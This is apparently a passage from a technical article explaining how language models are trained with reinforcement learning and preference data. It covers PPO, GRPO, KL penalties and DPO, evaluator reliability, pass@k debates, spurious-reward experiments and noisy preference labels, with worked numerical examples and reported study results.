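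To correct for using slightly old outputs, PPO multiplies each token's advantage A by a ratio ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the generator wrote it. If the ratio strays far from 1, the correction becomes very noisy. PPO therefore maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range.

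Suppose ε is 0.2 and the generator wrote a token with probability 0.10. If the token's advantage is positive, the update pushes its probability up until it passes 0.12, where the objective becomes flat and the gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the downward push ends at 0.08. Updates from other tokens sometimes move a probability the wrong way. If a token with a positive advantage drops to 0.07, for example, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the upward push continues. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, because every ratio is 1. It also isn't a hard limit, because updates from other tokens can still move a probability past the boundary.

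PPO gets its baseline from a *critic*, a second model that learns to predict the final score from an unfinished output. Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.3 halfway through a proof and 0.6 a sentence later. The tokens in that sentence receive a positive advantage, even if much of the rest of the proof is poor. REINFORCE usually gives every token the same advantage, so a good step in a failed proof loses probability along with the mistakes.

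The developer also has to decide how much to rely on the critic. PPO normally calculates advantages with a setting, λ, between 0 and 1. At 0, a token's advantage depends on the critic's next prediction, which keeps the noise low but passes on the critic's errors. At 1, it depends on the score the output actually received, which removes the bias caused by those errors but increases the noise.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why this arrangement needs so many resources. A standard setup for training on human preferences has four models: the generator, the critic, the reward model, and a frozen copy of the original generator for calculating the KL penalty. The critic has to be about as capable as the generator and roughly doubles the memory and computing needed. It can also be unstable when the only score is a 0 or 1 at the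 end, as is usually the case with a checker.

### GRPO

In 2024 DeepSeek published *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but replaces the critic with a comparison of scores within a group. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of outputs. Each output's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token in the output gets that same advantage.

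Take a maths problem with eight outputs, two of them correct. The checker scores the correct ones 1 and the others 0, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for each correct output and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantages are

correct: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

wrong: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

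The advantages of the two correct outputs add up to +3.46, and those of the six wrong outputs add up to −3.46. Each correct output is pushed up more than each wrong one is pushed down because there are fewer correct outputs.

If all eight outputs are correct or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The generator learns nothing from that group's scores, although the developer has paid to generate and check all eight outputs. This happens often on very hard or very easy prompts. A generator that solves a problem 1% of the time gets all eight wrong in 92% of groups, and one that solves it 95% of the time gets all eight right in 66%. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are all right or all wrong.

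*APPO* (2026) describes DAPO, ByteDance's training system, which includes a remedy called dynamic sampling. DAPO drops uniform groups and draws more prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. This keeps the uniform groups from diluting the update, but the computation used on them is still wasted.

Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) writes the advantages in terms of q, the fraction of the group that is correct. A correct output has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), and a wrong one has −√(q/(1 − q)). With one correct output in eight, these are +2.65 and −0.38. Liu and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which leaves out the division, so the lone correct output would have an advantage of 0.875. It is debatable whether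 this is an improvement, because a single success on a very hard problem may be the most useful output for the generator to learn from. Without the division, GRPO's advantages equal those from comparing each output with the average of the others, multiplied by a constant (7/8 for a group of eight).

A group average is a noisier baseline than a good critic. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this noise as proportional to 1/√G, where G is the number of outputs per prompt, so halving the noise takes four times as many outputs.

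Even without a critic, GRPO needs a lot of memory. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports two sets of experiments with sixteen outputs per prompt. With a 3-billion-weight model, memory use peaked at about 100 GB and training took about 10 hours. With a 7-billion-weight model, larger batches and a length limit four times as high, memory use peaked at about 370 GB and training took about 20 hours. At two bytes each, 3 billion weights occupy only 6 GB. The rest of the memory is used for things such as gradients, the optimiser's running averages and generating outputs.

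The ratio ρ has caused problems in training very large models. Many of these models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, and the probability they give a token can differ sharply between the software that generates outputs and the software that trains on them. One token with a huge ratio can then dominate an update. Clipping also removes the gradient from tokens outside the range, which may include rare tokens that begin a useful line of reasoning. Lambert describes two variants that address these problems. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole output, the geometric mean of its token ratios. CISPO limits how much weight a ratio can give a token but never sets the token's gradient to zero.

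### The KL penalty and its optimum

So far the only goal has been a higher score. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original generator, whose probabilities are p0(y). The goal is then to find the p that maximises

Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ p0).

The solution is

p(y) = p0(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the update rule from the boiling-water example, and the proof is short. Call the solution p*. Rearranging its formula gives r(y) = β ln( p*(y)/p0(y) ) + β ln Z. Putting that in place of r(y) turns the quantity to maximise into

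β ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*).

The term β ln Z does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at p = p*.

β is the penalty, in points of score per nat, for moving away from the original generator. If one output scores 1 point more than another, the optimum multiplies the odds in its favor by e^(1/β). That factor is 1.1 when β is 10, 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the output with the highest score. A very large β leaves the generator almost unchanged. An output that the original generator could never produce has p0(y) = 0 and keeps a probability of zero at any β.

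The penalty's effect depends on which generator it is measured from. In the boiling-water example, β was 1 and the reference point moved every round. After four rounds, the generator is the same as if it had been fully optimized once with β = 0.25 and the penalty measured from the original generator. A developer who keeps resetting the reference point effectively lowers β.

Real training stops well short of this optimum because it takes a limited number of noisy steps. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the score token by token, while GRPO adds it to the objective as a separate term. The penalty has become less common in training with checkers, and Lambert notes that many developers now switch it off. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which presents a variant of GRPO, omits it partly to save the memory needed to store the frozen original. Others keep it to limit the generator's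 drift, though Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

### DPO

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula for the optimum to train a generator directly from human comparisons. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The rearranged formula gives the score of any output at the optimum in terms of probabilities: r(y) = β ln( p(y)/p0(y) ) + β ln Z. Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over all possible outputs. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both outputs to a prompt, so it cancels:

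P(A beats B) = sigmoid( β ln( p(A)/p0(A) ) − β ln( p(B)/p0(B) ) ).

Everything on the right comes from the generator and a frozen copy of the original. The developer minimises the log loss that would normally train a reward model, but does so by adjusting the generator's weights. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) attributes DPO's popularity to this simplicity. The generator also becomes a kind of reward model, since β ln( p(y)/p0(y) ) works as a score. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), many researchers have used that implicit score to train other models.

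At the start p equals p0, so the predicted probability for every pair is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and 82 people in 100 prefer A, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.5. To match that, training must raise the odds of A against B by a factor of e^15, or about 3 million. If A is 300 tokens long, raising the probability of each token by only about 5% is enough.

Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall while the preferred output becomes less likely. If A's probability halves and B's drops to a tenth, the loss still falls, from 0.69 to 0.62. The probability they lose goes to other outputs, which nobody has compared. Standard DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it gets no feedback on what the generator writes as it changes. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting comparisons of the model's own recent outputs. In Lambert's account, one stage of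 training Tülu 3, a model with a fully published training recipe, used about a million such pairs.

### Costs and current practice

Direct comparisons of the reinforcement learning methods give mixed results. *AgentArk* (2026) used PPO and GRPO to train a model on scores for individual reasoning steps, with the same reward models for both. PPO was more accurate in six of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 percentage points, and GRPO needed much less compute. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) trained models to answer questions using a search engine. Its GRPO runs often broke down, while REINFORCE and PPO converged. PPO did better than GRPO on questions that needed a single fact, but worse on those that required combining several. Results like these depend heavily on the task and settings, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide.

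| Method | Compute | Memory | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n outputs and n scores for every reply used; no training | Generator and evaluator | No training run to fail |
| Fine-tuning on the best outputs | Many outputs per prompt, then supervised fine-tuning | One model in training; evaluator needed only beforehand | Similar to supervised fine-tuning |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | New outputs for every update | Generator and evaluator, plus a frozen copy if there is a KL penalty | Noisy, especially with few outputs per prompt |
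| PPO | New outputs for every batch; trains a critic as well | Up to four models, two of them in training | Clipping limits large steps; the critic can be unreliable with 0-or-1 scores |
| GRPO | A group of outputs for every prompt; uniform groups are wasted | As PPO, without the critic | Good in many maths runs; broke down often in the search test |
| DPO | No new outputs; two models process each pair | Generator and frozen copy | Simple to run, but the pairs go out of date |

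Developers usually combine several of these methods, according to published training reports. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning with GRPO until its results levelled off, then filtered the model's outputs into a set of about 800,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. About three-quarters were reasoning problems and the rest were general requests. DeepSeek then ran a final stage of reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, Alibaba used a similar process for its larger Qwen 3 models in 2025. The Chinese company MiniMax developed CISPO for its M1 model the same year.

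More recent reports describe an additional step called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer first uses supervised fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each area, such as maths or coding. A single student model then writes its own outputs and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist gives to each token. This provides feedback on every token, whereas a checker gives one score for the whole output. Lambert credits Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash with first documenting the modern version. Kimi K3 has nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each have more than ten. GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their full training methods, so outsiders cannot tell which update rule they use.

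## Why repeated training raises quality, and where the gains stop

Picking the best of several outputs raises quality because the outputs vary. If a generator's output quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 4 outputs is on average 1.03 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best of 16 is 1.77 standard deviations better, and the best of 64 is 2.34 better.

Suppose a developer draws 4 outputs per prompt in each round and trains the generator to imitate the best one. If it imitates perfectly, each new output is as good as the best of 4 original outputs, so the best of 4 new outputs matches the best of 16 original ones. A third round matches the best of 64, although the developer has drawn only 12 outputs per prompt. Ten rounds take 40 draws per prompt and match the best of 1,048,576, about 4.9 standard deviations above the original average. Real generators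 imitate imperfectly, but each round still keeps much of the previous round's gain.

This calculation assumes that the evaluator ranks outputs perfectly. Suppose instead that its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If the two are jointly normal, average quality rises by 0.6 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs is then expected to be 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 standard deviations better than average, a gain 40% smaller than with a perfect evaluator.

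More selection always helps in this model, because expected quality rises in a straight line with score. The model therefore can't explain why true quality sometimes falls, which requires errors concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose an evaluator ranks outputs perfectly except for one in a thousand, which has a fault that earns it a score 5 standard deviations above average, although its quality is 3 below. On average, the quality of the top-scoring output is 2.0 standard deviations above the mean with 64 draws, 1.5 above with 256 and 0.8 below with 1,024. This evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.97 with quality, compared with 0.6 for the evaluator that never causes a decline.

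### When judging is easier than producing

Selection needs an evaluator that can recognise when an output is better than what the generator usually produces. This is often possible because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but easy to check proposed factors by multiplying them.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. When the model gave one answer, it was within 1% of the correct values 20.2% of the time. When it kept 50 candidates, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time. But the candidate the model considered most probable was that close only 19.2% of the time, so the model's own confidence didn't help it choose. A reliable outside check that picked the best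 candidate could have tripled its accuracy.

The check can make many mistakes and still be useful. Feng and colleagues analysed an idealised case with two possible answers to each question and unlimited data. If the evaluator keeps a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones, training on what it keeps produces a perfectly accurate model as long as the generator's error rate is below

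1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The limit is the generator's error rate at which equal numbers of right and wrong answers pass the filter. If the evaluator keeps 90% of right answers (φ = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (ψ = 0.3), the limit is 75%. When the generator gets 700 of 1,000 questions wrong, the evaluator keeps 270 right answers and 210 wrong ones, and the new model learns the right rule. When it gets 800 wrong, the evaluator keeps 180 right answers and 240 wrong ones, and the new model learns the exact opposite.

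Judging an answer stops being easier than producing one when the judge has to redo the work. Checking a biography requires looking up every date, and a subtle gap in a long proof may be as hard to notice as the proof was to write. In tests cited by Gupta and Joshi, a judge without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

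Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't always help. When Feng and colleagues used language models to select news summaries written by Llama-2, the newer and stronger Llama-3 chose worse training data than Llama-2 did.

### How rare outputs come within reach

Training can also produce good outputs that the original generator almost never wrote. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the generator gets each one right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 3,000 attempts, so a group of eight outputs has a 0.3% chance of containing a solution. If the generator practises the same steps on easier problems until it gets each one right 50% of the time, that chance rises to 22%, and if it reaches 80%, the chance rises to 96%.

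*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training with a checker works by improving sub-tasks the model can already solve and joining them into lines of reasoning it lacked. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found evidence for this in arithmetic. They generated random calculations of 5 and 10 steps, which no model could have seen, and scored each answer by how close it was to the correct value. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights, was already good at short calculations. After training on the long ones, it scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, did not beat the best of 16 attempts by its own original version.

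### Gains from eight problems

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used GRPO and correct reference answers to train models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In one experiment, they trained each model repeatedly on the same eight maths problems. They chose problems that the model solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts.

Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by 29.7 percentage points. It also raised the model's score on a set of hard science questions by 10.5 points, although the training contained no science. At about step 300, the model's training score was within 1% of its maximum, and further training added at most 1.5 points on MATH-500. A version trained on 2,048 problems was no better at the same step.

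Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached the same stage after 55 steps but gained only 10.8 points on MATH-500. A judge found that the reasoning in many of its correct training answers did not support the answer, which suggests that the model had memorised the eight results. Once a generator gets every training problem right, even by memorising, GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. A rapid rise in the training score can therefore mean that the generator is learning very little.

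### How much data to generate in each round

Developers who fine-tune on selected outputs must decide how many to collect in each round. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spend Wisely* that increasing the number from round to round works better than the usual choice of keeping it fixed.

Each round introduces some random error because it learns from a finite sample. Later rounds correct most of the error from early ones, but the last round's error remains, so precision matters more towards the end. In a simple model where both the outputs and the evaluator's preferences follow bell curves, Yang and colleagues proved that the best number of outputs to select grows by a constant factor each round, doubling if the two curves are equally wide. Under more general assumptions, they proved that selecting the same number every round leaves a gap below the best achievable score with a probability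 of at least one in four, however many rounds follow.

They tested this on school maths problems with Llama-3-8B, keeping only solutions whose final answers were correct. They generated new versions of the problems so that the model could not rely on memorised answers. The table gives the final accuracy on held-back problems. They tried three constant and three linear schedules, and the table shows only the best of each.

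| Selected solutions per round | Standard problems | One added clause | Two added clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Constant: 25,600 | 64.0% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Linear: 7,680 more each round | 64.2% | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Doubling from 2,560 | 65.7% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

Doubling beat the best alternative at all three levels, by between 1.4 and 5.6 points. In a second experiment, on removing noise from images, a constant schedule kept up at first, then levelled off and got worse as the model overfitted. A linear schedule narrowly beat the growing one on the noisier images. The evidence therefore supports increasing the amount of data more strongly than it supports any particular rate of increase.

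### Where the signal runs out

Even a perfect evaluator can't help if the generator never produces a correct output. Rahman and colleagues ran into this problem with puzzles about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Their smaller models failed every puzzle in all 16 attempts, so the team could use only the larger ones.

Language models normally give every possible next word some probability, so few correct outputs are strictly impossible. But as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, training uses a limited number of samples, and a very unlikely output may never appear among them. Drawing more samples, training on easier problems first, or starting with a better model can help.

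*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs new ways of reasoning on problems where it produces no correct output. It proposes using a curriculum, an ordered sequence of training problems, to lead the model towards those problems.

Another limit is the loss of variety. Researchers measure it with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a generator solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a generator solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 15.5% and its pass@256 is 96%, because 256 attempts will usually include a solution to the second problem. Suppose training then reinforces a method that solves the first problem 90% of the time but never works on the second. Pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@256 falls to 50%. A user who asks once is more likely to get a correct answer, but the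 generator no longer produces solutions to the second problem, which later training could have reinforced.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue and colleagues started a dispute in 2025 with their findings on real models. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), they found that training with a checker often improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, only when k was small. With many attempts, the original models often solved more problems than the trained ones. This suggests that training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* adds that imitating a stronger model did raise pass@k, as one would expect if the original model's knowledge set the limit.

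*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) replies that a model can gain new abilities even as the total number of problems it can solve falls. During training, the researchers retested the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them, but losses on problems it could previously solve increasingly offset these gains. The researchers attribute the losses to overtraining, which reduces the variety of the model's answers whether or not the model has learned anything new.

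Chance could account for some of the newly solved problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row and, without any more training, a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts. But when the team trained only on the hardest problems, which the original model had failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. Chance can't easily explain that result, because pass@256 covers all the problems in a test, not just the newly solved ones.

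Other evidence for new abilities is mixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a long training run called ProRL, which kept extending what the model could solve on some hard coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but the gains levelled off on others. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. The researchers believe training built these behaviours from scratch, but the patterns could have been present at the start and too weak to detect.

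The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. Training that raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two only makes an existing output more likely, but it also makes the model useful for a task it almost always failed before. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes the current consensus as a middle position, in which training makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

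That edge depends on the model. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and the trained models rarely had more than 32 billion weights. A frontier system of 2026 may solve a problem often enough to learn from it even if a small model fails it 256 times. These experiments show how training can stall, but not where it stalls in the largest systems.

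### Better scores from random rewards

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, even a useless evaluator might sometimes appear to work. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving each output of Qwen2.5-Math-7B a random score of 0 or 1. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Correct scores raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Random scores and rewards for wrong answers usually failed to improve Llama models and OLMo 2, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

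Random scores should have no average effect, because they push every kind of output up and down equally often. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gain.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which here cancels further pushes on a token whose probability has already moved more than 20% in the same direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, because it would pass 1. Clipping can therefore cancel only downward pushes on that token, so its probability drifts upwards on average, which reinforces the model's existing behaviour.

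One such habit was writing Python code to work through a problem, although the model had no way to run it. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than those without. Without clipping, training no longer produced a reliable gain, though scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

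Wu and colleagues think the model had already seen the test. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test, both models scored zero. In the random arithmetic experiment, where the model could not have memorised the answers, only correct scores produced steady improvement. Clipping may still contribute by strengthening answers that the model remembers.

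Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the model. They could strengthen or suppress the gain on contaminated tests by adjusting the activity of selected neurons in those layers, which is good evidence that memorisation contributes to the gain. This doesn't rule out other causes, and the researchers also saw a small improvement on a clean test, which they attributed to better formatting and existing skills.

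Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, instead emphasise the strength of the model. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they calculated was too few to provide a useful signal. Removing clipping often improved their results, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found. A strong Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also gained from random scores, while a weaker Qwen maths model did not gain as much.

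Their explanation is that random scores do less damage when most outputs are already right. For a group of 16 outputs with n right answers, they calculate the average loss of useful signal as n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But correct scores would have supplied the same amount of signal, so random scores remove all of it on average in both cases. The calculation can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve. The strong Llama model's result could also reflect memorisation, because Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the original Llama model it was built from and the model that taught it.

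Part of the gain may come from starting scores that were measured too low, a problem that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue affects several papers of this kind. Graphcore Research's review, *Spurious Rewards*, gives the disputed starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as 49.4% and 64.3%. If the higher one is right and the final scores stand, random rewards added 6.5 points and correct rewards added 14.2. Shao and colleagues got the original model to 64.4% without training by making it begin each answer with a sentence about using Python. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they write that such large gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

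## Evaluators trained on poor data

The random scores in those experiments contained no information about the answers. Most reward models learn from data in which most labels are sensible, and how they fail depends on what is wrong with the faulty labels.

### How labels go wrong

The simplest defect is random mislabelling, when a rater misclicks or loses concentration and the error has nothing to do with the replies. Suppose careful raters would choose reply A over reply B with probability p, and accidents reverse a share ε of their choices. A then wins in the data with probability

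ε + (1 − 2ε) · p.

If A wins 82% of its comparisons with B (p = 0.82), the best-fitting gap between their scores is 1.5. When accidental errors reverse one choice in five (ε = 0.2), A wins only 69% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.81. A still scores higher than B, and every other pair also keeps its order as long as ε is below one half, so collecting more comparisons can largely make up for these errors.

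Errors can also cluster on hard prompts. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) contrasts two pairs of replies. In the first pair, one reply gets a requested appointment time wrong, and almost any rater would reject it. In the second, one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, so the choice depends on the rater.

An average error rate hides the difference between easy and hard pairs. Suppose raters make mistakes on 4% of 900 easy pairs and 60% of 100 hard ones. The overall error rate is under 10%, but most labels on the hard pairs are wrong. A reward model that fits those labels will learn the wrong order, and more labels from the same raters won't help.

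Clustering does less harm when the errors fall on close pairs and never outnumber the correct labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this with 300,000 simulated comparisons. The researchers drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes reversed labels most likely on close pairs, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The scaling trend they had found with noiseless labels still held, with a slightly looser fit.

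Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. If they split 60 to 40 between two replies, the best-fitting gap between the replies' scores is 0.41. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the evaluator is trained as if the raters were unanimous, and training keeps widening the gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead uses datasets with several raters per pair and trains on the share who chose each reply.

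Raters can also share a bias. If they choose the longer of two equally good replies 70% of the time, the reward model learns to score the longer one 0.85 points higher. More comparisons from the same people would make that figure more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Users rating replies to their own messages may favour the ones that agree with them.

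The last defect comes from how developers collect the data. If most of the good replies in a dataset come from one model, a reward model can learn to reward that model's style rather than the quality of the reply, even if every label is correct.

### Noise in public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in five public datasets using Cleanlab, an open-source program that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions.

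| Dataset | Who judged the replies | Entries | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These are rough estimates, because nobody checked the flagged labels by hand. The two highest figures may be much too high. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, contains 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of entries in the table, so the program seems to have assessed each reply separately. A mediocre reply that won because its rival was worse would then look mislabelled, even though the rater chose correctly.

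Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined an open-source reward model that had trained on HH-RLHF and found that it still gave a higher score to the reply that humans had rejected in 26% of pairs. An earlier version, which had not trained on the dataset, did so in 43%. Training also introduced errors in 8% of pairs, where the earlier version agreed with the human choice and the later one did not.

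The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo label the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both had ranked incorrectly. This suggests that many of the pairs in the second group have ambiguous or mistaken labels. GPT-4 Turbo's labels are weaker evidence than a second human opinion, since language models may share biases that people don't have.

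### What fails first as labels get worse

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a growing share of the grades in the HelpSteer2 dataset with random ones. Raters had graded each comparison on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight reward model on each version of the data and measured how often it picked the better reply on RewardBench, where guessing would get 50%.

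| Grades replaced | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% |

Accuracy fell first on reasoning and hard chat questions. With half the grades replaced, it had dropped by 18.5 points on reasoning and 9.2 on hard chat, but by only 1.9 on safety. The researchers suggest that safety preferences give a clearer signal, which withstands more corruption.

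The hard chat result is more convincing than the reasoning one. Accuracy on reasoning recovered when the researchers replaced more grades, and it was 66.8% for a model trained only on random grades. That model can't have learned to judge reasoning from its labels, so its score must reflect an accidental bias, such as favouring a certain length or format, that happened to suit the test.

Replacing half the grades with random ones reverses only about 21% of clear preferences, because a random grade points the wrong way three times in seven. In another test, the researchers moved every grade one step up or down, which can turn "slightly better" into "about equal" but never into "slightly worse". Average accuracy stayed at 84.6%.

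Afsharrad and colleagues used their own loss, designed for graded labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested ordinary Bradley–Terry training by swapping the winner and loser in some HH-RLHF pairs. For a model with 86 million weights, the average score gap between the two replies halved when 16% of labels were wrong. For one with 2 billion, it halved at 33%. Accuracy was much less sensitive, as one would expect when wrong labels shrink the gap before they change which reply scores higher.

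The correlation between the reward model's scores and output length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when the researchers swapped half of them. Swapping half the labels makes them random, but the reward model still ranks outputs, partly by length. Training generators on these scores would consistently favor longer outputs, which no rater intended.

### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied what reward models learn from real preference data. They used two datasets of conversations in which users judged the replies they received. PRISM has about 57,900 preference pairs from 1,400 users and includes replies from 21 language models. COMMUNITY has about 137,000 pairs from 770 users, and all four replies to each message come from the same model.

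The researchers trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets of each dataset. Each pair was used to train 20 models and held out from the other five. They kept each user's pairs together so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out one.

They defined the memorisation of a pair as

(average probability given to the user's choice by models that trained on the pair) − (the same average for models that did not).

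If the first average is 0.95 and the second is 0.60, memorisation is 0.35. A difference near zero can mean that the models all predict the choice well or all predict it badly, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately. They described each reply by 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request, and trained a small network to predict the averages from the differences between replies. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

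The reward models memorised easy pairs. The more strongly users preferred one reply, the better the models did on pairs they had trained on, but the strength of the preference made little difference on other pairs. A good reward model would instead recognise obvious cases from general rules and memorise only the difficult exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues think the models lower their training loss by widening score gaps on pairs where this is safe. In PRISM, the training loss used the strength of each preference, which could have encouraged this, but the same pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, where the loss did not use preference strength.

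The reward models also learned to tell the 21 language models in PRISM apart by style, without being given their names, and scored replies higher when they came from models that users generally liked. When a user preferred a reply from an unpopular model, reward models that had not trained on that pair were much less accurate. Those that had trained on it were only moderately less accurate, because they had memorised the exception.

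This shortcut wasn't available in COMMUNITY, where the competing replies came from one model. The reward models there did unusually badly on unseen pairs from users with no education beyond secondary school. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. They did not differ from the others in their English or in the topics they discussed, so the researchers attribute the result to how the data were collected. Differences in taste that the researchers' features did not capture could also explain it.

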